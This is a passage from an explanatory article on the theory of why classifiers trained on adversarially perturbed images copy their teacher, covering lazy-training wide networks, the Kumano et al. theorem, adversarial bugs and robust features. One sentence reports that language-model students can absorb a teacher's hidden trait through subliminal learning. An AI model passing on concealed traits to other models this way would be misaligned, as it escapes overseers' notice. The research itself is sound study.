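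In exchange, the hidden layer must be very wide. With enough units, training barely changes each unit's weights, but these small changes add up to a large change in the output, a regime known as lazy training. The required width grows at least as fast as the square of the number of pixels. For CIFAR-10 this suggests millions of units, although about 100 were enough in the team's tests on high-dimensional Gaussian data.

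Because almost every unit stays on the same side of zero for a given input, the gradient can again be written as a sum of training pictures. With the simplest loss, the perturbation of $x_n$ is parallel to

$$\frac{T}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}y_k\,\Phi(x_n,x_k)\,x_k+\xi_n ,$$

where $T$ is the teacher's training time. For ReLU units, $\Phi(x_n,x_k)$ is the probability that a random hidden unit is active on both pictures, so training pictures similar to $x_n$ count for more. Unlike in the orthogonal case, different pictures get different perturbations. The remainder $\xi_n$ comes largely from the teacher's random starting weights. It matters less as the number of pixels and the training time grow.

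The main theorem gives three conditions under which teacher and student classify an input $z$ the same way with high probability. The teacher's and student's approximate scores must each be far enough from zero, and the two must have the same sign. The last condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the theorem's contribution is a formula for each score and a guarantee that the errors in these formulas are too small to change the classification.

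Both scores add up the products $y_k\,x_k\cdot z$ over the training pictures, but with different positive weights. If $z$ consistently resembles one class more than the other, most of the products have the same sign, so the two scores probably will too, whatever the weights. If the products are evenly divided between positive and negative, the scores may disagree, and the theorem gives no conclusion. The theorem therefore covers "any data" in the sense that it assumes nothing about the data in advance, but it doesn't guarantee that students will succeed on every dataset.

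The theorem covers students trained on perturbed pictures or on the perturbations alone, though training on perturbed pictures requires more data. Kumano and colleagues tested both cases on synthetic data, on the MNIST digits 1 and 2, and on T-shirts and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST. They note that their analysis covers only low-level features, essentially the training pictures themselves, while deep networks probably also use more abstract ones.

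No extension to deep networks seems to have appeared by late 2026. The team later worked on other questions, such as whether adversarial training can make a transformer robust on new tasks (*Adversarially Pretrained Transformers may be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*). *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* includes a related calculation of how a training step on a noise input changes a student's prediction for a digit. That calculation relies on shared starting weights, which the wide-network theorem does not need.

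### Copying the teacher and learning the classes

In the orthogonal case, the perturbation term is the teacher's score $F(z)$ multiplied by a constant, so a student that follows it copies the teacher. $F$ is also a weighted sum of correctly labelled training pictures, so the student also learns how the two classes differ in the data. Wallace and Ilyas and colleagues are therefore describing the same process here, as one would expect if feature-space distillation is the right account.

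The calculation shows that the copying does not require the teacher's predictions to match the labels. In the example with 10,000 pictures and random targets, about half of the labels would differ from the teacher's predictions, because the perturbations are too small to change those predictions. The student still learns the teacher's rule from the direction of the perturbations. Nakkiran's experiment showed that a match between the teacher's predictions and the labels is not sufficient for learning.

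However, the orthogonal model cannot produce perturbations like Nakkiran's. Training leads every network to the same boundary regardless of its starting weights, so a perturbation that fools one network works equally well on all of them. The model therefore excludes what Crawford and colleagues call adversarial bugs, which are blind spots specific to one set of weights. The wide-network formula allows for such bugs in the remainder $\xi_n$. The theorem shows that this remainder is relatively small in an ordinary gradient step, but an attacker who searches for bugs, as Nakkiran did, could still find them.

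A student can also fit its labels without learning anything about the classes. *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* proves that a linear classifier can sort perturbations by label even when the network used to generate them has random weights and so has learned nothing. Trained language models can also copy a teacher without learning anything meaningful. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), students that pick up a teacher's hidden trait imitate its individual activations rather than its broader meaning.

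The theory does not establish whether the features a student copies are robust, and Kumano and colleagues state that they do not consider this question. In one of the synthetic tests in the wide-network paper, each point has 100 coordinates, with an average of $+0.3$ in one class and $-0.3$ in the other and a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the coordinates, rescaled to variance 1, has a usefulness of 0.95. The perturbations have a length of 0.01 and lower this usefulness by only 0.003. By the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, the sum is therefore a very robust feature, and a student that learns it from the perturbations has learned from leaked robust signal. But the same mathematics would also apply if the classes differed only in a pattern faint enough for the attack to reverse.
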